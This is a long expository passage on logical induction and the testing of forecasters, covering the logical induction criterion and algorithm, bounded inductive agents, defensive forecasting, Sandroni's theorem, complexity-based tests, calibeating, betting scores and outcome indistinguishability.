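Dragonevskiy's ladder limits a trader by the number of claims it can combine. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead limits the trader's computing time and lets it bet forever. The paper uses unexploitability to define good reasoning about mathematics. Roughly, a reasoner meets this standard if no efficient trader can make unlimited money from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount.

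Ordinary coherence is too strict a standard here, because a Dutch book against the price of an unproved theorem may take a very long time to find. In mathematics, an arbitrageur therefore differs from an informed adversary mostly in computing time, since an arbitrageur with unlimited time could work out every digit of π.

### Sentences as contracts

Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Traders can buy or sell contracts at these prices. The reasoner may revise its prices from day to day, but it must set them by a computable procedure.

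A slow theorem prover settles the bets. In the usual example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day n. The strategy turns the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't make an order jump.

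Many contracts stay unsettled for a very long time, and some never settle, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" that is still plausible. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it assigns true to every sentence the prover has output by then and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still contain contradictions that the prover's output has not yet ruled out, such as the same digit of π being both a 7 and an 8.

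### What counts as exploitation

Let $T_i$ be a trader's trade on day i, including the contracts it buys or sells and the cash it pays or receives. Let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if the set of all plausible values of its holdings,

$$\left\{\ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\ \text{plausible on day } n\ \right\},$$

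is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given prover, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one contract a day. If the prover outputs the sentence on day 20, the trader has spent 9.50 by day 19 and could still lose it all in some plausible world. From day 20 onward, every contract is worth 1, so each new purchase gains the trader 0.50. The value of its holdings never falls below −9.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

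A trader can also gain from contracts that never pay out. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but never proves either. A trader who buys ten contracts on one at 0.20 and ten on the other at 0.30 spends 5. In every plausible world, the contracts are worth at least 10, so the trader's gain counts as at least 5.

The criterion is stricter than a ban on Dutch books because it also counts gains that are only plausible. Suppose the price of a sentence falls toward zero, although the prover never refutes it. A trader can buy one contract when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, acquiring an unlimited number of contracts for less than 1 in total. The sentence might be true, so the plausible value of those contracts has no upper limit. A logical inductor's price for a sentence that the axioms leave open therefore can't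 approach zero, even though this trader might never make a sure profit.

### A trader in the digits of π

Let the nth sentence be "digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7". These sentences are easy to write but seem slow to check, because by day 100 the digit's position is about 10³⁰. Assume that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of the sentences that are true more or less often than one time in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom. Their example uses digits even further along in π.

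Suppose a market prices each of these sentences at 0.05. A trader buys one contract, waits for the prover to settle it, and then buys another. After 1,000 settled contracts, it has paid 50 and collected about 100. Because it never holds more than one unsettled contract and the share of 7s approaches one in ten, it can lose only a limited amount, while its gains grow without limit.

If the price were 0.15, the trader would sell instead. The price of the nth sentence on day n has to approach 0.10 to prevent both kinds of exploitation, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price does.

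The trader doesn't have the values of the digits it bets on. It profits by using the frequency of 7s, which the market's prices failed to reflect even though the information was available to the market. Once the price is 0.10, the market still doesn't have the digits' values, but this trader can no longer profit from that.

### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion for any computable prover. Each day it does the following:

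1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and treats it as making no trade if it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. **Limit their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader that can't lose more than b in any plausible world. Suppose a copy with a budget of 5 is already down 2 in some world and wants to place an order that could lose another 6 there. The algorithm halves the order.
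3. **Merge them into one trading firm.** The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the firm. Trader k joins on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite.
4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The copies' budgets, multiplied by their weights, add up to 2, so the firm can never lose more than 2. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while its other members could lose at most 2 between them, so the firm would exploit the market too. The algorithm can therefore prevent every trader on the list from exploiting the market by preventing the firm from doing so.

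To set the prices, the algorithm first reads the firm's strategy for the day. A simple adjustment rule would raise the price of every contract the firm wants to buy and lower the price of every contract it wants to sell, in proportion to the size of the order, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only contracts that cost 1 and sells only contracts that cost 0, and neither kind of trade can make money.

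The algorithm then searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day n in any world. Over all days, the firm's gains add up to less than 1.

Without continuity, such prices might not exist. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader who buys at any price below 0.5 and sells at any other price always profits, because the sentence is true whenever the trader buys and false whenever the trader sells. If the trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, they have to be zero at some price between buying and selling, and the market can set that price.

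A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use the same idea to neutralize a bettor whose strategy they know, so prices set this way needn't reflect any knowledge at first. A logical inductor acquires its knowledge from the prover through the traders. As the prover settles more sentences, traders with successful strategies can place larger orders and so have more influence on later prices.

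### Proving good reasoning by designing a trader

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many desirable properties from the criterion, usually by assuming that a property fails and then designing a trader that would profit.

**Learning provable patterns early.** Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still has a proof, because it can be checked by running the program on n, but the run may take an enormous number of steps.

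If the market's price for the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one contract, wait for the proof, collect 1, and start again. It would gain at least 0.10 each time and never have more than 0.90 at risk. The same strategy works for any threshold below 1. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 1, no matter how long the prover takes to confirm it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

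A similar trader enforces logical relations between sentences. Suppose the market prices sentences in groups of seven, and exactly three in each group are true. If the seven prices add up to more than 3, the trader sells one contract on each sentence, and if they add up to less, it buys one on each. The prices must eventually total about 3 long before the prover can determine which three sentences are true. Paleka and colleagues used the same sort of arbitrage to test language models, but here the prices must eventually satisfy every relation that an efficient trader can list.

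Suppose the sentences that a market prices at about 0.80 come true only 70 percent of the time. A trader who sells whenever the price is near 0.80 gains about 0.10 per contract on average. A logical inductor therefore can't stay miscalibrated in this way. A full proof must also show that the trader's unsettled contracts stay within its budget.

The theorem applies, though, only if the share of true sentences settles to some value. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't, with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster say that the same remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should price each sentence at 0.50. But each complete cluster contains at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so the overall share of true sentences can swing from above 90 percent to below 10 percent and back.

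The reasoner looks badly miscalibrated most of the time, although no reasoner with the same computing power could be expected to do better. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the calibration error returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. An examiner who relied on a calibration table could therefore mistake unavoidable ignorance for bias.

### Why the criterion says little about any particular day

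A logical inductor can have absurd beliefs for any finite length of time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if somebody sets all of its prices to zero on day 23. The same is true if somebody ruins its prices for the first million days. Each trader can trade only a limited amount each day, so a finite number of bad days can never produce an unlimited gain.

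Therefore, no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. A Dutch-book test measures how much an arbitrageur can win from a given set of answers, whereas the criterion requires only that a trader's winnings have some limit.

The limit can be enormous. In the algorithm above, the firm's total gain stays below 1 and its other members can lose at most 2, so the copy of trader k with budget b could win almost $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ before the proof rules out any further gain. For trader number 100 with a budget of 1, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰, so the theorem allows it to win a full contract every day for far longer than the age of the universe.

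Nor can anyone calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to learn. Suppose a program could tell us, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the price will always be within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

- One search looks for a proof of the sentence.
- The other looks for a day after the program's deadline on which the price is still too low.

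If the sentence is provable, the first search will succeed. If it isn't, the price must approach a limit below 1, so the second search will succeed. But no program can decide in general which sentences are provable from axioms that can describe computer programs, so no program can predict the deadlines.

The π trader gives an idea of how long learning might take. Suppose the prover needs about 2ⁿ days to settle the nth sentence. If the trader buys its first contract on day 10, it has to wait until about day 1,024 for it to settle. If it then buys another, it has to wait until about day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. A trader that held several contracts at once could profit sooner, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders for simple proofs rather than speed. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory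 provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

The criterion also doesn't protect a market against a stronger adversary. Suppose a market prices every sentence about a remote digit of π at the correct 0.10, and an adversary has enough time to compute the digits. Like the bettor who already knew the weather, the adversary profits from every contract, by 0.18 on average, and can do so forever. The market may still be a logical inductor, because this adversary isn't a polynomial-time trader. Its profits show that the market lacks some facts, but not that the market made a mistake it could have avoided with the methods available to the traders.

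### The limiting beliefs are exploitable

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a trader could keep buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. The limiting prices are also coherent, with a price of 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one. An efficient trader could still exploit a market that posted these limiting prices every day, even though they seem to be the perfected version of the reasoner's beliefs.

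To see why, suppose the language can describe an endless series of coin tosses and the axioms don't constrain how the coins land. The first $m$ tosses have $2^m$ possible sequences. The prices of these sequences add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than $2^{-m}$.

Each day, the trader sells everything it holds and spends 1 on the next sequence in a list of all sequences of every length. Because the prices never change, it gets its money back each time and is never down by more than 1. When it comes to the cheapest sequence of ten tosses, its money buys at least 1,024 contracts. The coins might have landed that way, so its plausible gain is at least 1,023. Longer sequences allow still larger gains, without limit, so the trader exploits the market. (Strictly speaking, nobody can compute the limiting prices, so they don't qualify as a market under the original definition, but the definition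 of exploitation still applies to them.)

An ordinary logical inductor can avoid exploitation by moving its prices. If this trader's orders become large enough to matter, the price rises when the trader tries to buy and falls when the trader tries to sell, so the trader loses money on the round trip. The criterion therefore constrains how a reasoner responds to traders as well as what it ultimately believes.

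Exploitability clearly doesn't show ignorance of mathematics here, because the limiting prices are right about every sentence the axioms can settle. The trader gains only on sentences the axioms can't settle, and it gives up each gain the next day without ever collecting the money.

One response is that the criterion is too strict and should count fewer gains as exploitation. It could ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. It could also require the trader's wealth to grow toward infinity and stay high, which would exclude a trader whose wealth occasionally spikes but probably wouldn't solve the problem. A different trader could follow a path of ever cheaper sequences, buying one contract at each step and keeping them all. Its total spending would be limited, and if the coins landed that way, every contract would pay.

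Defenders of the criterion find the result puzzling but not damaging. It is puzzling because it conflicts with the intuition that a reasoner's beliefs should move toward an ideal state that itself meets the criterion. However, logical inductors fit this intuition in another way, because they come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones.

An unpublished result, known from an informal description, also suggests that a looser criterion would make little practical difference. The looser criterion might accept a reasoner whose prices never change, but only if somebody had tailored those prices to a particular prover, so that the reasoner had all its answers built in and never needed to learn. According to this result, any procedure that satisfies the looser criterion with *every* prover also satisfies the original one. If so, the two criteria agree about procedures that can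 learn from any prover.

### Every logical inductor as a market

The algorithm sets its prices by simulating a market of traders. Another logical inductor could work differently, but some market containing all the polynomial-time traders would still produce the same prices.

In the argument, one more trader joins the market and takes the opposite side of every trade the others make. If the others want to buy ten contracts, it sells them ten, so the orders balance. The extra trader loses whatever the others gain. Because the prices are unexploitable, the others' gains have an upper limit, provided their budgets are suitable. If this limit is 3, an extra trader with a budget of 4 never runs out of money. If the prices were exploitable, it eventually would.

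An extra trader that only opposes the others would balance the orders at *any* prices. To make the market settle on the inductor's prices, it can also offer to buy contracts below those prices and sell them above, but then its strategy must have the inductor's prices built in. The representation shows that a market can describe any logical inductor, but not that the inductor's knowledge came from many small traders, since all of that knowledge could be in the extra trader.

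### From beliefs to decisions

An agent that can price bets still has to decide which ones to take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that choosing the option with the highest expected value according to a logical inductor fails, because this requires sensible beliefs about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The agent only observes the reward from the option it takes.

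They therefore apply the idea of competing traders directly to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It competes with a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it satisfies two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
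- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payment x, which may change from round to round, and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and promises x. The promised amount is always correct, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x.

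Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its tests pay 0.50 on average, so the agent can't go on rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499 or 0.4999. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.50 and x. Since the agent can't keep overestimating its rewards, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must nearly always choose the digit when x is below 0.50 and the certain payment when x is above 0.50.

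The same reasoning protects the agent from Dutch books in the long run. If the agent can always refuse a bet and keep a guaranteed amount, a hypothesis can recommend refusing, and the agent must learn to earn at least that amount on average.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The winner chooses the agent's option, pays its bid, and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money until it can no longer win auctions. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so the agent never permanently dismisses a hypothesis because of early bad luck.

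The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only slightly more. If a hypothesis had enough time to run the agent's program, it could always recommend an option that the agent was not going to choose and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that promise, so it would never have grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. The restriction to weaker adversaries is therefore necessary for this kind of agent.

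These guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could give us the odds at which to bet on a particular mathematical conjecture. They leave open whether their criterion could be extended to require the kinds of coherence a logical inductor has.

### Guarantees for a finite list of traders

If the list of traders is finite, the logical induction algorithm can guarantee a limit on each trader's winnings that holds from the first day. Suppose the list contains 1,000 traders, each with a budget of 1 and an equal share in the firm. The algorithm can keep the firm's total gain below 1. For any one trader, the other 999 can reduce the firm's value by at most 0.999, so that trader can win no more than 1,000 × 1.999, or 1,999. Over a million days, this averages less than 0.002 a day.

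Unlike the original criterion, this version gives a number that an examiner could check. But the algorithm would still have to find suitable prices for every contract each day, which could take a very long time. It would also protect the market only against the 1,000 chosen strategies with these small budgets.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more practical approach: choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then use standard approximation methods such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices. They leave open whether these prices would respect logical patterns in practice. Dragonevskiy's experiments tested a related idea by training language models against traders limited to a few claims, but those traders looked only for contradictions. For a market to learn how common 7s are in π, its set of traders would also need to include one that bets on frequencies.

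## Tests of forecasters that ignorance can pass

The logical induction algorithm can stop its traders from profiting before it has learned anything, because it reads their strategies before setting its prices. Similarly, a weather forecaster who knows no meteorology can often choose probabilities that a given opponent can't exploit, or that a given test is unlikely to reject. Low exploitability might therefore be no evidence of knowledge.

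### Defensive forecasting

In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a game between a forecaster and a bettor. Each day has three steps:

1. The bettor announces a rule S(p) for how many contracts on rain it will buy at each price p, with negative numbers for sales.
2. The forecaster names a price.
3. It rains (y = 1) or stays dry (y = 0), and the bettor gains S(p)(y − p).

Suppose the bettor's orders vary continuously with the price, like those of the traders in logical induction. The forecaster can then always name a price at which the bettor gains nothing:

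- If the order is zero at some price, the forecaster names that price and no trade takes place.
- If the order is never zero, it must be positive at every price or negative at every price, since a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. A bettor who buys at every price will buy at a price of 1, and a contract that costs 1 never pays more than 1.
- A bettor who sells at every price will sell at a price of 0, and a contract sold for nothing can't make the seller a profit.

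The bettor's money never grows, whatever the weather does. This is the price-finding step of logical induction for a single contract.

The forecaster can make terrible forecasts without losing money to a weak bettor. Suppose the bettor checks only whether the forecasts have been too low or too high on average. It buys if there has been more rain than the forecasts implied, and sells if there has been less. The forecaster defends by naming 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and can name either when the forecasts have matched the rain on average. In a town where it rains on odd-numbered days and is dry on even ones, a forecaster who names 0 when they match will give rain a probability of 0 on every rainy day and 1 on every dry day. The Brier score is 1, the worst possible, yet this bettor never makes money. A bettor who noticed the pattern could win the full value of a contract every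 day.

Vovk and colleagues therefore defend against a bettor who checks, for each forecast value, how often it rained when the forecast was close to that value. They tested a simplified version of the resulting forecaster on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost identical to those of a standard formula based on past frequencies. After the switch to zeros, it lowered its forecasts fairly quickly. The bettor can also use other data, such as the day's air pressure, which forces the forecaster to use them too.

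The forecaster can learn the answer from the bettor. A bettor who knows it will rain will buy at any price below 1, so a forecaster who sees this order can set the price at 1 and be exactly right. Recording the price before the first bet prevents this copying, but it doesn't help if the forecaster can work out the bettor's strategy in advance.

### Calibration without knowledge

The defense relies on the bettor's bets varying continuously with the price, for the same reason that logical induction does. In a counterexample by Dawid, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so anyone who names a single number each day will be badly miscalibrated. A defensive forecaster's prices approach 0.5. A bettor who bought whenever the price was 0.499 and sold whenever it was 0.501 would win about 0.50 a day, but a continuous bettor can't switch between buying and selling that sharply.

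Randomising solves this problem. If the forecaster chooses between 0.49 and 0.51 by tossing a coin, the weather can no longer depend on which number comes up. The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, without knowing anything about the weather.

One way to pass such a test uses only past records. Ideally, the forecaster would name a number that equals the frequency of rain on past days with that forecast. If no such number exists, there are two neighboring forecast values where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. The forecaster can randomise between them so that the expected errors nearly cancel.

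Suppose the forecaster uses ten values, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.10. A bound proved by Foster and Hart implies that the expected calibration score after t days is at most about

$$0.0025 + \frac{10(\ln t + 1)}{t}.$$

This is 0.013 after 10,000 days and 0.0026 after a million. The first term comes from the gaps between the ten values.

### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a large class of tests, including ones more sophisticated than calibration, cannot expose such a forecaster. Each test in this class returns "pass" or "fail" after a fixed number of days of forecasts and outcomes. For any such test, if a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with at least 95 percent probability, whatever those probabilities are, then there is a random method of forecasting that passes with at least 95 percent probability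 on *every* possible sequence of weather.

The proof uses an imaginary game between the forecaster and a player called Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster wants to pass the test, and Nature wants the forecaster to fail.

1. Let Nature move first, by choosing a probability distribution over weather sequences and telling the forecaster what it is. The forecaster can state the true probabilities and pass with at least 95 percent probability.
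2. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who may randomise does just as well when moving first.
3. The forecaster therefore has a random method that passes with at least 95 percent probability even if Nature knows the method and picks the worst sequence for it.

The ordinary minimax theorem covers only games with finitely many moves. There are infinitely many possible forecasts, so Sandroni used Ky Fan's more general version.

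The result is easier to understand in a town where the weather is as random as a coin toss. An expert there says 50 percent every day, and the test must pass that expert at least 95 percent of the time. Every sequence of weather is equally likely, so anyone who always says 50 percent will pass on at least 95 percent of all sequences. The impostor needs a cleverer method only for the few remaining sequences.

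Sandroni's theorem also covers many betting tests. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 and never risks more than it has. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. A test that fails every forecaster against whom the bettor reaches 20 is therefore of the kind Sandroni describes. An ignorant forecaster who knows the bettor's strategy can keep the bettor below 20 with at least 95 percent probability, even if the bettor's orders change abruptly in response to small changes in the forecast.

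The theorem means that passing the test is weak evidence of knowledge, but failing it is still informative. A forecaster who states the true probabilities fails at most 5 percent of the time, so one who fails probably wasn't stating them.

An examiner can get around the theorem by accepting a test that some real experts will fail, such as one that requires a Brier score below 0.10. No ignorant method can guarantee that score, but an expert in the coin-toss town would score 0.25 and fail too. Similarly, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score because nobody can bring it to zero in every climate.

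Another way is to assume something about the weather. The economist Stewart notes that results like Sandroni's usually require that an expert be able to pass the test whatever the true process is. *Testable forecasting* (2021) studies the case where the examiner restricts the possible processes. One restriction is exchangeability, which means rearranging the days doesn't change the probability of a sequence. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for this case that an ignorant forecaster can't be confident of passing, but the test needs an infinite record. The impossibility result still holds for finite data.

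### Testing against an informed rival

An examiner can also get around this result by comparing the forecaster with somebody who knows the probabilities. Suppose a coin toss each morning sets the chance of rain at either 0.9 or 0.1. A forecaster who can't see the coin should say 0.5. If a single-forecaster test passes forecasters who give the true probabilities, it can't reliably reject this forecast, because 0.5 is the true probability given everything the forecaster can see. A rival who sees the coin will say 0.9 or 0.1 and can make money from the difference, as Model B did from Model A.

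This is also why Sandroni's proof fails when there is an informed rival. In the single-forecaster game, Nature's random choice between two climates amounts to a third climate, and the forecaster can state that third climate's probabilities. But those probabilities can't match the forecasts of a rival who knows which climate Nature chose. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made this argument in 2008 and proved that a comparative test can identify the informed expert in a fixed number of days, unless the two sets of forecasts are nearly the same.

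The test compares the probabilities that the forecasters assigned to the outcomes that occurred. In the example, the ratio of the rival's probability for the observed weather sequence to the impostor's grows by a factor of about e^0.37 a day. It typically reaches 20 after about eight days and 1,000 after about 19. If the rival states the true probabilities, the impostor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being ahead by a factor of 20.

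The economists Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes how it groups days by the forecasts of all the experts together. Model A is calibrated when judged alone, but on the days when Model B forecasts 0.9, A's forecast is off by 0.4. B is calibrated on every set of days. Feinberg and Stewart proved that an informed expert always passes this test in the long run, while an impostor tested alongside one fails for all but a mathematically small set of possible climates.

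These guarantees hold only if the rival knows the true probabilities, and an examiner may have no way to find such a rival. Without one, the winner of a comparison may just be less ignorant than the loser.

### Tests that require hard computation

Sandroni's proof shows that a suitable forecasting method exists, but an ignorant forecaster may be unable to compute it. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, use this limit to design tests that an ignorant forecaster with realistic computing power can't reliably pass.

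A toy version of such a test looks at five days of weather. If it rains on all five, the test fails any forecaster who gave this less than a 5 percent probability. Otherwise everyone passes. An expert who states the true probabilities fails less than 5 percent of the time, because the expert can fail only if five rainy days had a true probability below 5 percent and happened anyway. An impostor who knows the test can pass by forecasting a 60 percent chance of rain every day, which gives five rainy days a probability of about 8 percent.

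Fortnow and Vohra replace the five rainy days with sequences that are hard to find. They treat wet and dry days as ones and zeros that encode a number followed by a list of possible factors, such as 91 followed by 13 and 7.

- If the list isn't the complete prime factorization of the first number, the forecaster passes.
- If it is, the test looks up the probability that the forecaster gave to this list once the first number was known. The forecaster fails if it was below 5 percent.

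A computer can check a factorization quickly. Each number has only one correct list of prime factors, so an expert who states the true probabilities fails the test less than 5 percent of the time.

An impostor has to pass on every sequence, including one that begins with a huge number and continues with its factors. It must therefore assign the correct factors at least a 5 percent probability before seeing them. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing random lists from the forecasts and checking them, which would take about 20 attempts on average. So the impostor would need to be able to factor any number efficiently.

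Computer scientists haven't proved that efficient factoring is impossible, but the assumption still stood at the end of November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had reduced the cost of attacking an old form of encryption that relies on factoring, but that longer keys remained secure. Rumors also spread that month that an AI company had found a fast factoring algorithm. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found that no company had published one. Aaronson, the computer scientist whose blog post had set off much of the speculation, rejected the rumor, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

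A large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). A second test by Fortnow and Vohra would withstand even a factoring breakthrough, because an impostor could pass it only by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers consider these problems much harder than factoring.

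Both tests mainly serve as proofs of principle, because a forecaster can fail only if the weather encodes the answer to a hard problem. Limits on computation also don't stop an ignorant forecaster from passing ordinary calibration tests. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that for every calibration test, researchers have found a polynomial-time method that passes it without knowledge.

### Calibeating

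A forecaster can also lose to a rival who knows nothing more about the weather. In a simple example from Foster and Hart, the rival waits for each day's forecast, then announces how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast. If it has rained on 40 percent of the days on which the forecaster said 70 percent, the rival says 40 percent. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the rival beats the forecaster's Brier score by about the size of the forecaster's calibration score.

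The rival has to use the frequency so far, since the final frequency isn't available until the end. This costs surprisingly little. On the *i*th day with a given forecast, the extra squared error is at most 1/i, and these costs add up to no more than ln n + 1 over n days. If the forecaster uses m different values, the rival's Brier score after t days is at most

$$R + \frac{m(\ln t + 1)}{t},$$

where R is the forecaster's refinement score, the part of its Brier score that would remain if every label were correct. This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an enemy of the rival picks both.

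Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain every day for 1,000 days, and it rains on 400 of them. The calibration score is 0.09 and the refinement score is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.33. The rival's Brier score is at most 0.248, so it would earn an average of at least 0.08 a day by trading against the forecaster under the squared-error market rule.

To find out whether an adversary has better information about the world, an examiner could correct the model's prices in this way and then measure how much the adversary still wins.

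The calibeating rival may be miscalibrated, in which case another rival could calibeat it. Foster and Hart avoid this with a randomised procedure that is both calibrated and calibeating. A forecaster that uses Foster and Vohra's method has almost no calibration error, so a rival gains almost nothing by calibeating it. Its ignorance shows up in its refinement score, and only a rival that is better at telling wet days from dry ones can exploit it.

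### Betting scores

The statistician Glenn Shafer measures evidence by a bettor's winnings. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), he lets a skeptic buy any payoff that can't be negative for its expected value under the forecast. The betting score is the factor by which the skeptic multiplies the money at risk. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 may merit attention and that people might consider 100 or 1,000 conclusive.

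The Kelly bettor who gave rain a probability of 0.9 when the price was 0.6 made a bet of this kind. If it rained, her money grew by half, so her betting score was 1.5. That score equals 0.9/0.6, her probability for the outcome that occurred divided by the probability implied by the price.

Scores from successive bets multiply as long as the skeptic reinvests the money. The skeptic needn't plan the bets in advance, and the forecaster can predict rain one day and temperature the next. In Shafer's example, someone starts with $1, never risks more than the money they have, and has $1,000 after a year or two. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, the chance of ever reaching $1,000 would be at most one in a thousand.

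Betting scores also account for failed attempts. Suppose a scientist tests 20 chemicals and finds an effect only with the last, at the 5 percent significance level. In betting terms, she bet $1 on each test, lost the first 19 bets and got back $20 from the last, so she only broke even. Shafer adds that this score may be too harsh if she could have made more flexible bets and the earlier results were promising.

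As with fixed stakes, a large score may only mean that the bettor knew more than the model. A bettor who already knows the weather doubles its money every day against Model A and has 1,024 times its starting amount after ten days. To test how well a model uses its own information, the examiner has to choose a bettor with no more information than the model.

A small score is weaker evidence, because another bettor might have scored higher. And if the forecaster knew the betting strategy in advance, the score may be small only because the forecaster chose forecasts to counter it.

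### Predictions that a limited tester can't tell from reality

Vovk's forecaster defends against one betting strategy at a time, though that strategy can combine many. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) instead requires predictions to withstand every tester in a specified class. A tester receives a person's data and an outcome, such as whether the patient survived for five years. The outcome is either real or simulated from the predictor's probability. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every tester in the class, the rate at which it labels outcomes "real" differs by at most ε between the two cases. Researchers have used the idea in a protocol for debates between AI systems.

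This condition is equivalent to a limit on exploitability. Let A(i, o) be 1 if the tester says "real" for person i with outcome o, and 0 otherwise. Construct a bettor who buys

$$s_i = A(i,1) - A(i,0)$$

contracts on person i's survival. The bettor buys one contract if the tester accepts only survival, sells one if the tester accepts only death, and otherwise doesn't trade. If the predictor's price is p and the outcome is o, the bettor's average profit is the average of s(o − p). This is exactly the difference between how often the tester accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts simulated ones. If no tester in the class can find a difference larger than ε, then no corresponding bettor can win more than ε per person on average.

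Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

- **No access:** the board sees patients' files and outcomes, but not the program's predictions.
- **Sample access:** the board also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample.
- **Oracle access:** the board can ask the program for predictions about any other patient, real or invented.
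- **Code access:** the board can read the program itself.

Sample access is closely related to multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated overall and within every group of people on a long list. If the list includes smokers over 60, for example, about 70 percent of the patients in that group with a predicted survival probability of 0.7 must survive.

To build such a predictor, Dwork and colleagues start with any predictor and look for a tester that can distinguish its simulated outcomes from real ones. They use the tester to find where the predictions are too high or too low, adjust them to reduce the error, and search again. Each adjustment brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the search must end. The final predictor can be much simpler than the process that determines real survival.

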